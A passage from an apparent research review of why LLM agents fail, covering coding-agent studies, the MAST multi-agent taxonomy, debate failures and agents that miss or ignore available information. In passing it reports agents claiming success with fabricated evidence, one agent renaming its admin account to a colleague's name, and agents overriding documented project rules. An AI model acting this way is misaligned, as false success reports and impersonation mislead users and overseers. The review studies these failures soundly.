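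### What successful runs do differently

False claims turned out to be just as common in successful runs as in failed ones, and the same may be true of other habits that are common in failed runs. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs, but the agent acted on at least one such sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

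They conclude that recovery depends less on seeing an error than on acting on it. That is probably right, but the measure exaggerates the difference between failed and successful runs. In failed runs, it counts only responses before the point of no recovery, which usually came within a few steps of the decisive error and often before any visible sign. Successful runs have no such cutoff, so the agent had the whole run to respond.

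Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after the point where recovery was no longer possible. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps working on the wrong problem, and this work accounted for 39% of all steps taken after that point. In 26%, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence at some stage, usually after recovery was no longer possible.

Several studies have found that failed runs are longer than successful ones, so long runs look like a warning sign. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found this too, and also found that agents in failed runs often located the right files. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that 80% of one agent's successful runs finished within 25 rounds, while 80% of its failed runs finished within 54.

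Harder tasks take longer and fail more often, so longer runs would fail more often even if the extra steps did no harm. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs and compared successes and failures in pairs that controlled for difficulty. In these comparisons, longer runs were instead more likely to succeed. Success was associated with gathering context and validating the patch, and with the order in which agents read, edited and tested.

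This fits the premature stopping in DoGBench, but step count isn't a good measure of premature stopping, because an agent can stop investigating early and then spend a long time drafting and revising. Liu, Silva and colleagues found no clear relationship between the cause of a failure and the length of the run. They also found that agents put almost no more effort into harder tasks than easier ones.

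The studies differ on how much the scaffold matters. Mehtiyev and Assunção find that the model accounts for both the outcome and the agent's strategy, while differences between scaffolds are superficial and shrink as models improve. Zhao and colleagues find that changing the scaffold made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4, which passed 35% to 40% of its runs, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate from 19% to 40%. This discrepancy may come from the tasks or the models tested. For example, a scaffold that handles the terminal badly could lower pass rates more on command-line tasks than on code repairs.

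Mehtiyev and Assunção also looked at tasks whose results the usual measures of difficulty couldn't explain. These tasks were hard mainly because they required knowledge of the field and reasoning about the software's architecture (how its parts fit together). The complexity of the patch mattered less. A project's maintainers have this knowledge, and an outsider can work out some of it from the code. The researchers leave open whether better searching would be enough to supply the rest.

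### Comparing the shares

| Study | What the researchers labelled | What the shares measure | Main shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 failed command-line runs | One cause per run | False premise 30.7%, knowledge gap 24.0%, specification neglect 14.9% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 342 failures on 150 issues | Approximate share of cases | Flawed reasoning 65%, knowledge deficiency 25%, environment 10% |
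| Wang and colleagues | 188 failed code patches | Runs with a false claim behind a defect | 67.6% |
| Liu, Silva and colleagues | 1,267 documentation patches | Any number of causes per patch | Use of the interface not examined 36.0%, decisive evidence missed 33.1%, search stopped early 30.1% |

Knowledge gaps account for about a quarter of failures in both of the studies that have a category for them, and environment problems account for about a tenth. These shares are less comparable than they look because the studies define the categories differently. Zhao and colleagues limit knowledge gaps to fields, tools and APIs, whereas Liu, Liu and colleagues also include facts about the codebase, many of which would count as false premises in Zhao and colleagues' taxonomy. One study's environment category covers obstacles outside the agent's control, while the other's includes cases where the agent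 set up its tests incorrectly.

The finding that agents rarely invent things outright is better supported. Only 11.3% of the confirmed false claims in the SWE-bench Pro runs concerned a wrong or nonexistent object, and 6.1% of documentation patches contained invented content. In both studies, agents more often described real software inaccurately, for instance by treating something that holds only under some conditions as a general rule.

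The results on requirements may differ because the studies categorised and counted errors differently. Specification neglect, which means ignoring or forgetting an explicit requirement, caused 14.9% of the command-line failures. In Wang and colleagues' study, a third of the false claims behind defects were about requirements, but most of these came from agents that had understood the requirement and applied it to too many or too few cases. Zhao and colleagues' annotators could have labelled such errors a false premise about the task. The first figure is also a share of runs, while the second is a share of claims.

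Other differences come from the work. In Terminal-Bench, any result that passes the tests succeeds, so there is no category for failing to consider the reader. The documentation study has no category for lacking technical knowledge because its agents had access to the code. When an agent didn't know how a feature behaved, the researchers could treat this as a failure to look it up.

None of these taxonomies has a category for failures caused by facts the agent couldn't have obtained, and the benchmarks are built in ways that limit such failures. The developers who checked SWE-bench Verified removed issues with unclear specifications. SWE-bench Pro spells out the required behaviour in detail, and DoGBench excludes tasks that need context from outside the public project or the agent's instructions. A company's own tasks don't go through this selection, so unavailable information could cause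 many more failures there than on these benchmarks.

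## Why do systems of several agents fail?

Most of the coding agents described so far worked alone. In a multi-agent system, several agents share one task, and each has its own instructions and input. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents playing executives, programmers and reviewers who pass the work along in stages. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator agent plans the work and delegates it to separate agents for web pages, files, code and the command line. In a debate, every agent answers the same question, reads the other answers and revises its own.

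Dividing the work lets each agent concentrate on one part of it. But each agent has only the information that reaches its own input, so the agent that has to act may lack a fact that another agent has already found. An agent may also give up a correct answer because the majority disagrees. A single agent working alone can still forget or overlook a fact, but it can't fail in either of these ways.

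*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor agent that had to log in to an account through a second agent, which handled the phone app. The phone agent had information about the required username format but didn't pass it on, and the supervisor didn't request it. The logins kept failing, and the task failed as well.

### MAST and its 14 failure modes

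That example comes from the study behind MAST, the most widely used taxonomy of multi-agent failures. Six annotators developed it from 150 runs of five systems, using grounded theory. They labelled small batches of the same runs, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. An LLM judge then applied the taxonomy to a larger collection, which has 1,642 runs from seven systems in the latest version of the paper (October 2025). The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama.

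| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share | Does it concern information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% | No |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% | No |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% | No |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% | Yes, the agent had it |
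| | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | No |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2% | Partly, progress can be lost |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete data | 6.8% | Yes, someone may have had it |
| | Task derailment | The agents drift from the objective | 7.4% | No |
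| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't share something another needs | 0.85% | Yes, another agent had it |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what it was told | 1.9% | Yes, the agent received it |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent does something other than what it reasoned | 13.2% | No |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2% | Sometimes, if an exchange is cut short |
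| | No or incomplete verification | The agents check too little | 8.2% | No |
| | Incorrect verification | The agents check and reach the wrong verdict | 9.1% | No |

The shares add up to 100% even though a run can have several failure modes, so they appear to be shares of all labels rather than of runs. If the average run had three labels, about 20% of runs would include a failure to ask for clarification.

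Later papers quote different numbers because the study grew. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the first version, which covered five systems and 150 tasks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later version with just over 200 runs from seven systems, where the three groups had 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% of the labels. The first group was then called "specification issues". The latest version still has some of the older shares in its other charts.

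The size of the public dataset is also uncertain. *ToMAS* (2026) reports 1,642 runs in the release, while *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports 1,242 in the main file.

Lost history, withheld information and failure to ask for clarification together account for 10.45% of the labels. In the first two cases, an agent in the system had the missing information. A failure to ask is harder to classify, because the label means only that an agent should have asked. Another agent or the user may have had the answer, or no one may have had it.

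Communication is a smaller problem than the name of the second group suggests. The group's most common mode is reasoning-action mismatch, in which an agent decides on one step and takes another, and an agent working alone can do that too. Withheld information and ignored input, which do require a second agent, together account for less than 3% of the labels. ToMAS also found few clear cases when it looked for runs in which one agent had misjudged what another knew. It coded 217 runs from MetaGPT alone, all with labels from this group, and ended up with 39 clean test questions from all the systems it used. Its filter was strict, so 39 is a minimum.

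Withholding may be rare here because agents that can read the same conversation have less to withhold. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that agents in the systems behind MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace. The paper itself studies agents that have private information and act for different people. An assistant arranging a contract with another company's assistant, for example, has a lot it could withhold, and some of it should stay private. The paper adds failure modes that MAST lacks.

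Developers also report failures outside MAST's list. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures that developers reported on GitHub into 65 types. About 63% of the reported failures belonged to types that MAST doesn't cover, although MAST makes finer distinctions in how agents coordinate. A percentage from MAST is therefore a share of only the failures on its list.

### Changing the roles and the workflow

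Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on two systems. In ChatDev, they had seen junior agents end a discussion before it covered every requirement, so they rewrote the role descriptions to let only the senior agent end it. Separately, they changed the workflow from a straight line to a loop that ran until the agent playing chief technology officer judged the reviews satisfactory.

The other system, AG2, used two agents to solve school maths problems. The researchers first added a verification step to the prompt, then tried three agents, one to solve the problem, one to write code for it and one to check the result.

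| System and test | Original | Revised prompts | Revised workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, writing small programs (ProgramDev) | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, writing single functions (HumanEval) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, maths (GSM-Plus) | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, maths (GSM-Plus) | 84.25% | 89.0% | 88.83% |

The largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, looks less secure because it may represent only five more successful programs. The three ProgramDev scores match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32. Even with the new workflow, ChatDev failed most of these tasks. With GPT-4, the three-agent maths team did hardly better than the original pair, while a better prompt raised the score by five points.

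These changes altered who could end a discussion and how the agents checked the work, and they brought some gain without giving the agents any new facts about the task. Cemri and colleagues conclude that such repairs help but that reliable systems will need deeper structural changes.

### The same labels on IT operations

Many of MAST's failure modes can occur in a single agent, so researchers can apply it to one. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses outages in cloud services. The tasks come from ITBench, a benchmark of IT work. Several of the researchers had also worked on MAST.

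| Model | Runs | Average recall (share of the true causes found) | Failure modes per failed run | Runs with lost history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

As its runs grew longer, GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the alerts it was supposed to investigate. Gemini never did, so this information failure seems to depend on the model and how it handles long inputs.

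Sebin and colleagues also compared failed runs with successful ones, to separate fatal failures from harmless ones. Repeated steps were harmless, and over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs had them. Stopping too early, not recognising when to stop and losing history were fatal. They call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure across all three models compared, and Gemini's failed runs had it much more often than its successful ones, but their closing summary lists it among the failures that agents can recover from. They also name failure to ask for clarification as a major cause of failure in smaller models, especially Granite and Llama, but the comparison included neither, and they give no figure.

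MAST has no failure mode for evidence that an agent never collected. *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, which studied the same kind of agent on the same benchmark, traced whether the evidence for the correct diagnosis had ever reached the agent. Often it hadn't, because the agent never examined the faulty component or didn't yet know which data would matter. In only a few cases, the agent had the evidence and ignored it.

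A chain of dependent services usually connected the faulty component to the symptom, and the agent didn't follow that chain. When the researchers rearranged the investigation to go from symptoms towards causes, without adding any information, the models were right in a majority of repeated attempts 14% to 70% more often. An engineer who has worked on a system for years knows which services tend to bring down which others, and would look there first. An agent could plausibly learn that on the job, though the study didn't test this.

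### How debates settle on a wrong answer

Unlike the phone agent and its supervisor, agents in a debate all see each other's answers, so the problem is how they use them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* covers 7,300 debates about finance, medicine, general knowledge, ethics and code, among open-weight models of very different sizes. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers built their taxonomy from the 3,211 of those that lasted more than one round. GPT-5.4-nano, a small language model, did most of the labelling, with several labels per debate.

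Failures of recovery or correction, in which the agents didn't repair a mistake, appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. Failures of consensus, in which they agreed too soon or kept changing their minds, appeared in 83.4%. To find out which errors distinguish failure, the researchers also labelled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The comparison leaves out code and adjusts for the mix of subjects, so its figures for failed debates differ a little:

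| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery or correction | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus or decision | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, and so were errors in using tools or evidence. The researchers conclude that agents in successful debates also make mistakes, but recover from them. This agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found in command-line tasks. The conclusion is partly true by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has left some mistake uncorrected. The labelling may also widen the difference in recovery. The researchers hid the outcome of successful debates from the model that assigned the labels, but they say the failed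 debates were labelled from summaries of how they had failed.

Their controlled comparisons avoid this problem. They ran the same questions, changed one feature of the system at a time, and counted wrong answers. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several sources. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. A hierarchy reduced how often the group changed its answer but not how often it was wrong. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect.

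Retrieval also reduced premature consensus and wrong framing. So in some debates that an annotator would label "premature consensus", the agents settled on a wrong answer at least partly because none of them had the facts. The label describes how the group behaved and gives a reader no reason to suspect a missing document. The rates for tools and evidence don't reveal the problem either, since they are the same for successful and failed debates. A count of labels can therefore miss the importance of missing information, even when it matters more than any other feature tested in an experiment.

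Anyone could look up these facts, so the result is about access to documents rather than experience of a workplace. But failures caused by missing workplace knowledge might also be labelled as poor reasoning or hasty agreement.

In 13.5% of debates, a minority of agents started with the right answer but the group finished with a wrong one. In another 5.8%, the correct minority persuaded the others, so groups adopted a minority's right answer about three times in ten. On ethical questions, correct minorities prevailed in only 1.9% of debates and lost in 28.8%. Adding another agent with the right answer might not help such a group. The researchers found that larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but suppressed more correct minorities.

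### Where errors enter long runs

An error in a debate is usually visible within a round or two, but in longer tasks it can pass through plans, messages and stored notes before anything goes visibly wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to trace errors back to where they entered. They used 88 failed runs from Who&When, a collection where people have marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, and 8 runs from MAST's data. One of the 8 had a correct answer, which leaves 95 failures.

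Anthropic's Claude, a language model, made all 96 annotations, with a separate instance for each run. Each instance was given a written protocol and one worked example. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the annotations. The results are best treated as leads for human readers to check.

According to these annotations, the typical error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared about two thirds of the run's length later. In 58 of the 95 runs, the error came from planning or carrying out a step, often as a wrong decision or an invented fact. In 37 of the Who&When runs, Claude placed the origin before the step that people had marked as decisive. The two labels can both be right, because the decisive error need not be the first.

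In 72% of cases, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all failures. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. Restoring an earlier state would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy, so a restored agent would have followed it again.

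This result can be consistent with the IT operations study, where the agents had rarely collected the evidence they needed, because the two studies measured different things. Wang, Wen and colleagues counted anything in the record that conflicted with the agents' mistaken belief, whereas the IT researchers looked for the evidence that supported the right diagnosis. For example, an agent that blames the database for an outage may have seen that the database is healthy but have no data on the service that failed. Researchers will classify this failure as ignored evidence or missing evidence depending on which fact they look for.

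In 26 of Who&When's 58 runs of Magentic-One, a content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A text search found these cases, so the count doesn't depend on an annotator's judgement. In most of these runs, the original labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator. The filter may not have been the first thing to go wrong in each run, but a taxonomy without a category for it will lead annotators to blame an agent's reasoning.

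### Facts that no agent has

Whether information was missing also depends on whether the annotator considers one agent or the whole team. The supervisor that couldn't log in lacked the username format, but the team had it because the phone agent knew it. In this report's terms, the format was unsought information for the supervisor, since it could have asked. The phone agent contributed to the failure by not passing the format on.

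More experience of the workplace wouldn't directly fix that, because the fact was already in the system and the agents needed to share it. It could help indirectly. After one failed login, a supervisor with a memory would know the format, and a phone agent might learn what its supervisor tends to need. Neither kind of memory helps with a file that one agent has just found. The agent has to report it during the run.

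In other cases, no agent has the fact but somebody at the workplace does. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

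An annotator could accurately label this as a bad decision, a message to the wrong person or a failure to notice that nothing was happening. But an employee who had worked there for a few months would probably have known where the repository was and not needed to ask. MAST's labels describe the mistakes made in trying to find the repository, but not the missing knowledge that experience would have supplied.

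## Do agents lack the information they need, or fail to look it up and use it?

False premises were the most common cause of failure in the command-line study, but the category includes both agents that never looked for a fact and agents that had it and drew the wrong conclusion. Telling these cases apart requires checking what information the agent had received before it acted. Several studies from 2026 do this, at least in part, for tasks including online shopping, customer service and software projects.

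### Reading too little, or overlooking what was read

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on each of two benchmarks. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate nine simulated everyday apps, including email and shopping, filled with an imaginary user's data. ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household tasks, such as cleaning an object and putting it away.

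The researchers focused on actions that change something, such as placing an order. In their main example, a user asks the agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing. If the agent places the order without checking the cart, it buys those three items too.

Three of the seven AppWorld labels concern information. The agent may have never requested the relevant data, retrieved it but ignored the part that mattered, or assumed a value or format it had never seen. For example, an agent might assume that a card's identifier is named "card_id" when the app uses "payment_card_id". Each run has one main label. Jiang and colleagues combine unrequested data and assumed values or formats as "incomplete", which accounts for 11 of the 30 failures (36.7%). Ignored data accounts for 10 (33.3%). The other 9 had causes such as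 faulty logic, a misread instruction or giving up early.

In the "incomplete" failures, the agent didn't look up information that it could have read in the apps. One agent had to delete a payment card from every app, but it deleted the card from one and assumed that no other app stored it. An agent that remembered earlier tasks might have known which apps store cards, but this one could have found out by checking them.

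A count of 11 in 30 runs is compatible with a true share of about 22% to 54%, and the range for a count of 10 is almost the same. The sample is therefore too small to show which kind of failure is more common. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the labels, and the researchers describe no human check.

In ALFWorld, 20 of the 30 failures were labelled "overlooked" and 8 "incomplete". A script assigned these labels by checking how far the agent got. If the agent saw enough of the right objects but didn't finish the task, the script counted the failure as overlooked information. The figure of 20 is probably too high, because the script would give the same label to an execution error, such as an agent picking up a mug and then walking in circles until it ran out of steps.

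An experiment gives better evidence that agents could have found what they needed. Jiang and colleagues tested two additions, neither of which gave the agent any fact from outside the apps. They first added instructions to explore the apps before starting and to inspect data instead of guessing. Success on AppWorld rose from 42.0% to 60.4% on the harder tasks and from 63.7% to 72.0% on the easier ones. They then added a second agent, which checked each proposed change against the data before it took effect, and success rose further to 62.6% and 78.0%.

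Asking the agent to criticise and revise its proposed actions without collecting new evidence lowered its success rate slightly, to 40.1% on the harder tasks. The agent often rejected an action because of another wrong assumption about the apps.

The researchers also ran ACE, a system that writes down lessons from earlier tasks and so comes closer to learning on the job. It succeeded on only 7.1% of the harder tasks that it finished running. The released version could add lessons but not remove them, and its notes outgrew the model's input limit partway through the test, so the result is weak evidence about memory in general.

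### Evidence that agents misread or overrule

An agent can also look in the right place and still not act on what it finds. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TiGanEval, a benchmark of 64 software engineering and research tasks. Each task has five requirements. The user's first instruction covers at most two of them, and the agent can discover the rest from the project's code and records or by running experiments.

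In the researchers' running example, an online checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so if an agent builds the module as requested, the retries will charge customers twice.

On the first attempt, eight frontier models each scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with a complete one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. The agents then had up to three more attempts. After each attempt, a simulated user reported what had gone wrong.

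The researchers assigned one main cause to each of 100 failures:

| What the agent did | Failures | Did the agent have the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a rule documented in the project with its own, and defended it | 25 | Not clear from the label |
| Ran a check that showed the problem, and never fixed it | 21 | Yes |
| Fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 | Not clear from the label |
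| Followed the owner's mistaken belief against the project's records | 10 | Not clear from the label |
| Never ran the check that would have settled the question | 5 | No, but it could have |
| Broke a requirement it had already met | 4 | Not an information failure |
| Got stuck in a loop, ran out of budget or otherwise broke down | 24 | Not an information failure |

The first five causes, which Liu and colleagues describe as mishandling evidence, add up to 72. Most of the breakdowns came from small models. Among the larger models, at least 68 of 82 failures involved mishandled evidence.

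The researchers write that the two largest groups "overrule evidence rather than miss it". If so, the agent had the evidence in at least 46 of the 72 cases. But they also describe agents that never opened the deciding record, and such an agent could easily make up a rule that contradicts the project's own. Only 26 cases are clear. In 21, the agent ran a check but didn't act on the result, and in 5 it didn't look for the information.

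The 72% figure can't be applied to ordinary work. The researchers removed requirements from the instructions but made sure the agent could recover each one. That design was bound to make failures to find or use evidence common, and it ruled out failures caused by unavailable information.

How the information reached the agent also mattered. The simulated user described consequences, such as a customer being charged twice, but never stated the rule. The frontier models still had not met 40% of the reported requirements after two more submissions. The same models met 84% of those unmet requirements when the full instruction stated the rule. A manager correcting an agent at work may well describe only what went wrong, and an agent that remembers the complaint could still miss the rule.

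Barke and colleagues have a separate category for misread tool output, which includes cases where the agent considered only part of the output. Their 170 failed runs span 11 task settings, which they report in four groups, and the shares differ a lot between the groups:

| Category of the critical failure | Retail help desk (39 runs) | Cloud incidents (42) | Web and file tasks (44) | Other datasets (45) |
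|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread tool output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Didn't follow instructions or plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Under-specified user intent | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invented information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
| Misunderstood the user's goal | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Blocked by a safety or access rule | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |
| System failure | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
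| No tool for the request | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Invalid tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

Misread output is the most common category overall, with about 52 of the 170 runs (31%). In these cases the agent had received output that contained the fact it needed.

Failures labelled as invented information are harder to classify. In the run with the invented file path, the agent had downloaded a paper to one location and then tried to open it at another that didn't exist. The correct path was in the record, so the agent failed to use information it had. An agent that makes up a value because nobody can supply it would get the same label.

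### Facts that the agent has to ask for

A third of the help-desk failures in that table are labelled "under-specified user intent". The label applies when a necessary fact appears nowhere in the record up to that point, and the agent either went ahead without it or didn't ask for it. An agent that never asks a customer which size they want would therefore get the same label as one whose customer doesn't know, so some of these failures may not be missing context in the narrow sense.

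The help-desk agent could ask a simulated customer questions and look up orders, so in many of these 13 failures it probably didn't look for information it could have found. All 13 failures come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

Automatic labelling may entirely miss failures in which the agent should have asked the user a question. Barke and colleagues had GPT-5 diagnose the help-desk runs three times, both with and without extra evidence about broken rules. It never chose "under-specified user intent" for any run that the human annotators had put in that category, which was their largest. With the extra evidence, it identified every case of misread output. The model can detect a misreading from the contradiction it leaves in the record, but nothing in the record shows that the agent should have asked a question.

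In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) tested what happens when the same facts are harder to reach. They ran 18 tasks from τ-bench, the retail benchmark Barke and colleagues also used, under three conditions with four OpenAI models. The customer, the facts and the test for success stayed the same throughout.

In the first condition, direct access, the agent operated the shop's tools itself. In the second, it had no tools and sent its requests to one assistant, Vega, which could handle all of them. In the third, six assistants each controlled part of the system, and the agent knew their names but not what they did. Each assistant answered only questions within its own role and would not tell the agent which other assistant to ask.

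| | Direct access | One assistant | Six assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 83% | 74% | 45% |
| Failures in 216 trials | 36 | 56 | 118 |
| Failures where the agent never tried to change anything | 10 | 27 | 94 |
| Failures where the agent acted incorrectly | 23 | 25 | 19 |

With direct access, most failures were incorrect actions. With six assistants, slightly fewer failures were incorrect actions, but in many more the agent never got far enough to act. In 72 of the 118 failures, the agent had approached someone who held a fact it needed but hadn't obtained that fact. In another 12, it never approached the right person. In 10 more, it had every fact it needed but never tried to act. Moving the facts was enough to make missing information the main reason for failure, so a share measured on a benchmark with everything in one place may be a poor estimate of the share in an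 office where colleagues hold different pieces.

The newer models were much better at obtaining facts. Each model had 54 trials with the six assistants:

| Model | Failures to obtain a fact | Incorrect actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 10 | 5 |

GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 65% of these trials and failed in about 19. Failing to obtain a fact accounted for roughly half of its failures, compared with nearly four fifths for GPT-5.2. Going from one assistant to six clearly lowered the success rate only for the two older models. For the two newer models, the estimated drop was 11 percentage points, but the margin of error includes zero.

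Some failures labelled as incorrect actions may involve missing information. Under the written rule, a failure counts as an acquisition failure only if the agent attempted no action. An agent that guessed a value and acted on it would be placed in the incorrect-action group, even though Hsu and Lu describe agents in that group as having obtained the information.

The researchers also caution that they can't attribute the 72 failures to the agents. GPT-5.5 played all the assistants, with its extended reasoning switched off, and may have answered badly or refused reasonable requests. A failure gets the same label whether the agent asked a clumsy question or an assistant gave a faulty answer. The label therefore doesn't show whether the agent could have got the information by asking a better question, or whether the information was unavailable whatever it asked.

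Learning on the job could teach an agent which of these six assistants does what, but that knowledge might help less than expected, because getting a useful response was often harder than finding the right person. Every model contacted at least 62% of the people it needed, but GPT-5.2 got only 27% of them to carry out the required step, compared with 75% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Hsu and Lu propose giving the agent a list of who can do what as the next experiment, which would show how much that knowledge helps.

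Liu and colleagues give a rough idea of how often facts are missing from the project in real work. Their annotators read 100 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out something that turned out to be necessary. Users added useful requirements later in those sessions, and the annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of these from what had already appeared, including test results and error messages.

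The remaining 48% of requirements presumably had to come from the user. Some were probably standing preferences that an agent could remember from earlier work, and others may have been decisions the user had just made, but the annotators didn't separate the two. These figures count requirements, not failures, and the agent could have asked about many of them.

### Knowledge of a field or a website

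An agent can read everything it is given and still lack the knowledge a task requires. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tests agents on 436 tasks in professional programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. One task is to draw a standard outdoor badminton court, which requires knowing the court's dimensions as well as how to use the software. The best agent completed 24.4% of the multi-step tasks in a single program.

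The researchers name lack of domain knowledge as a recurring cause of failure, along with poor planning and trouble locating things on the screen. Supplying this knowledge helped somewhat. In one version of the test, agents could ask a human expert to carry out a step, but they rarely did, even when uncertain. Gaps in this knowledge can therefore persist because agents don't seek help.

*LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 374 tasks drawn from questions that people posted online and from the use of real products. The best system, Manus, completed 35% of them, compared with 69% for people. One reason agents failed was that they lacked the background to find information on unfamiliar websites. An agent that remembered its last visit to a site could avoid some of these failures. Since a public website works in much the same way for everyone, the agent's developers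 could also give it this background in advance.

### How large is each kind of failure?

The categories don't match, but most fit one of three groups: the agent had the fact, the agent could have found it, or the record doesn't show which. This comparison excludes the ALFWorld runs because the script's labels include too many execution errors.

| Study | Failures | Never sought the fact | Had the fact and didn't use it | Unclear | Other causes |
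|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, AppWorld | 30 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Hsu and Lu, six assistants | 118 | 12 | 10 | 72 | 24 |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 | 5 | 21 | 46 | 28 |
| Barke and colleagues | 170 | No separate category | 52 | 38 | 80 |

Unused information is the best supported of these. It accounts for between a fifth and a third of failures in three studies, across quite different tasks and models. With six assistants, the share was only about 8%, because most failed runs ended before the agent had obtained the facts. These counts are cautious. Including ignored instructions, as was done for the command-line runs, raises the share in Barke and colleagues' data to as much as 55%.

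The share of failures in which agents didn't look up the information they needed is much less certain. In the TiGanEval failures, it could be between 5% and 51%, depending on how many of the unclear cases involved agents that never opened the relevant record. The AppWorld figure of 37% comes from only 11 runs of one small model. Telling that model to look first improved its results, which is stronger evidence than the count that the problem is common.

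None of the studies reports what share of failures happened because the agent couldn't obtain the information it needed. The AppWorld and TiGanEval tasks make the necessary facts available to the agent, which almost rules out such failures. Some of the 72 unanswered requests in the six-assistant condition may be failures of this kind, and so may some of the 21 failures that Barke and colleagues attribute to under-specified intent, but nobody has checked whether a better question would have produced an answer. ProSoftArena and LiveAgentBench show that agents lack background knowledge, but they don't establish what fraction of failures this causes.

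## What do developers have to correct in everyday use?

Benchmarks probably understate how often missing context causes failures, because their designers mostly leave out tasks that depend on a project's unwritten conventions and history. Even tasks taken from real projects lose some of their background. In an analysis of flawed coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that the issues behind these tasks often came from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so they don't always make clean, isolated tasks.

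Logs of developers working with agents come closer to everyday conditions, as do agents' code changes that the maintainers of real projects rejected.

### How often developers push back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something had failed.

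An LLM judge still gave 87.5% of these sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. A correction is therefore often a step towards an acceptable result, and shares of corrections aren't directly comparable with shares of failed benchmark runs.

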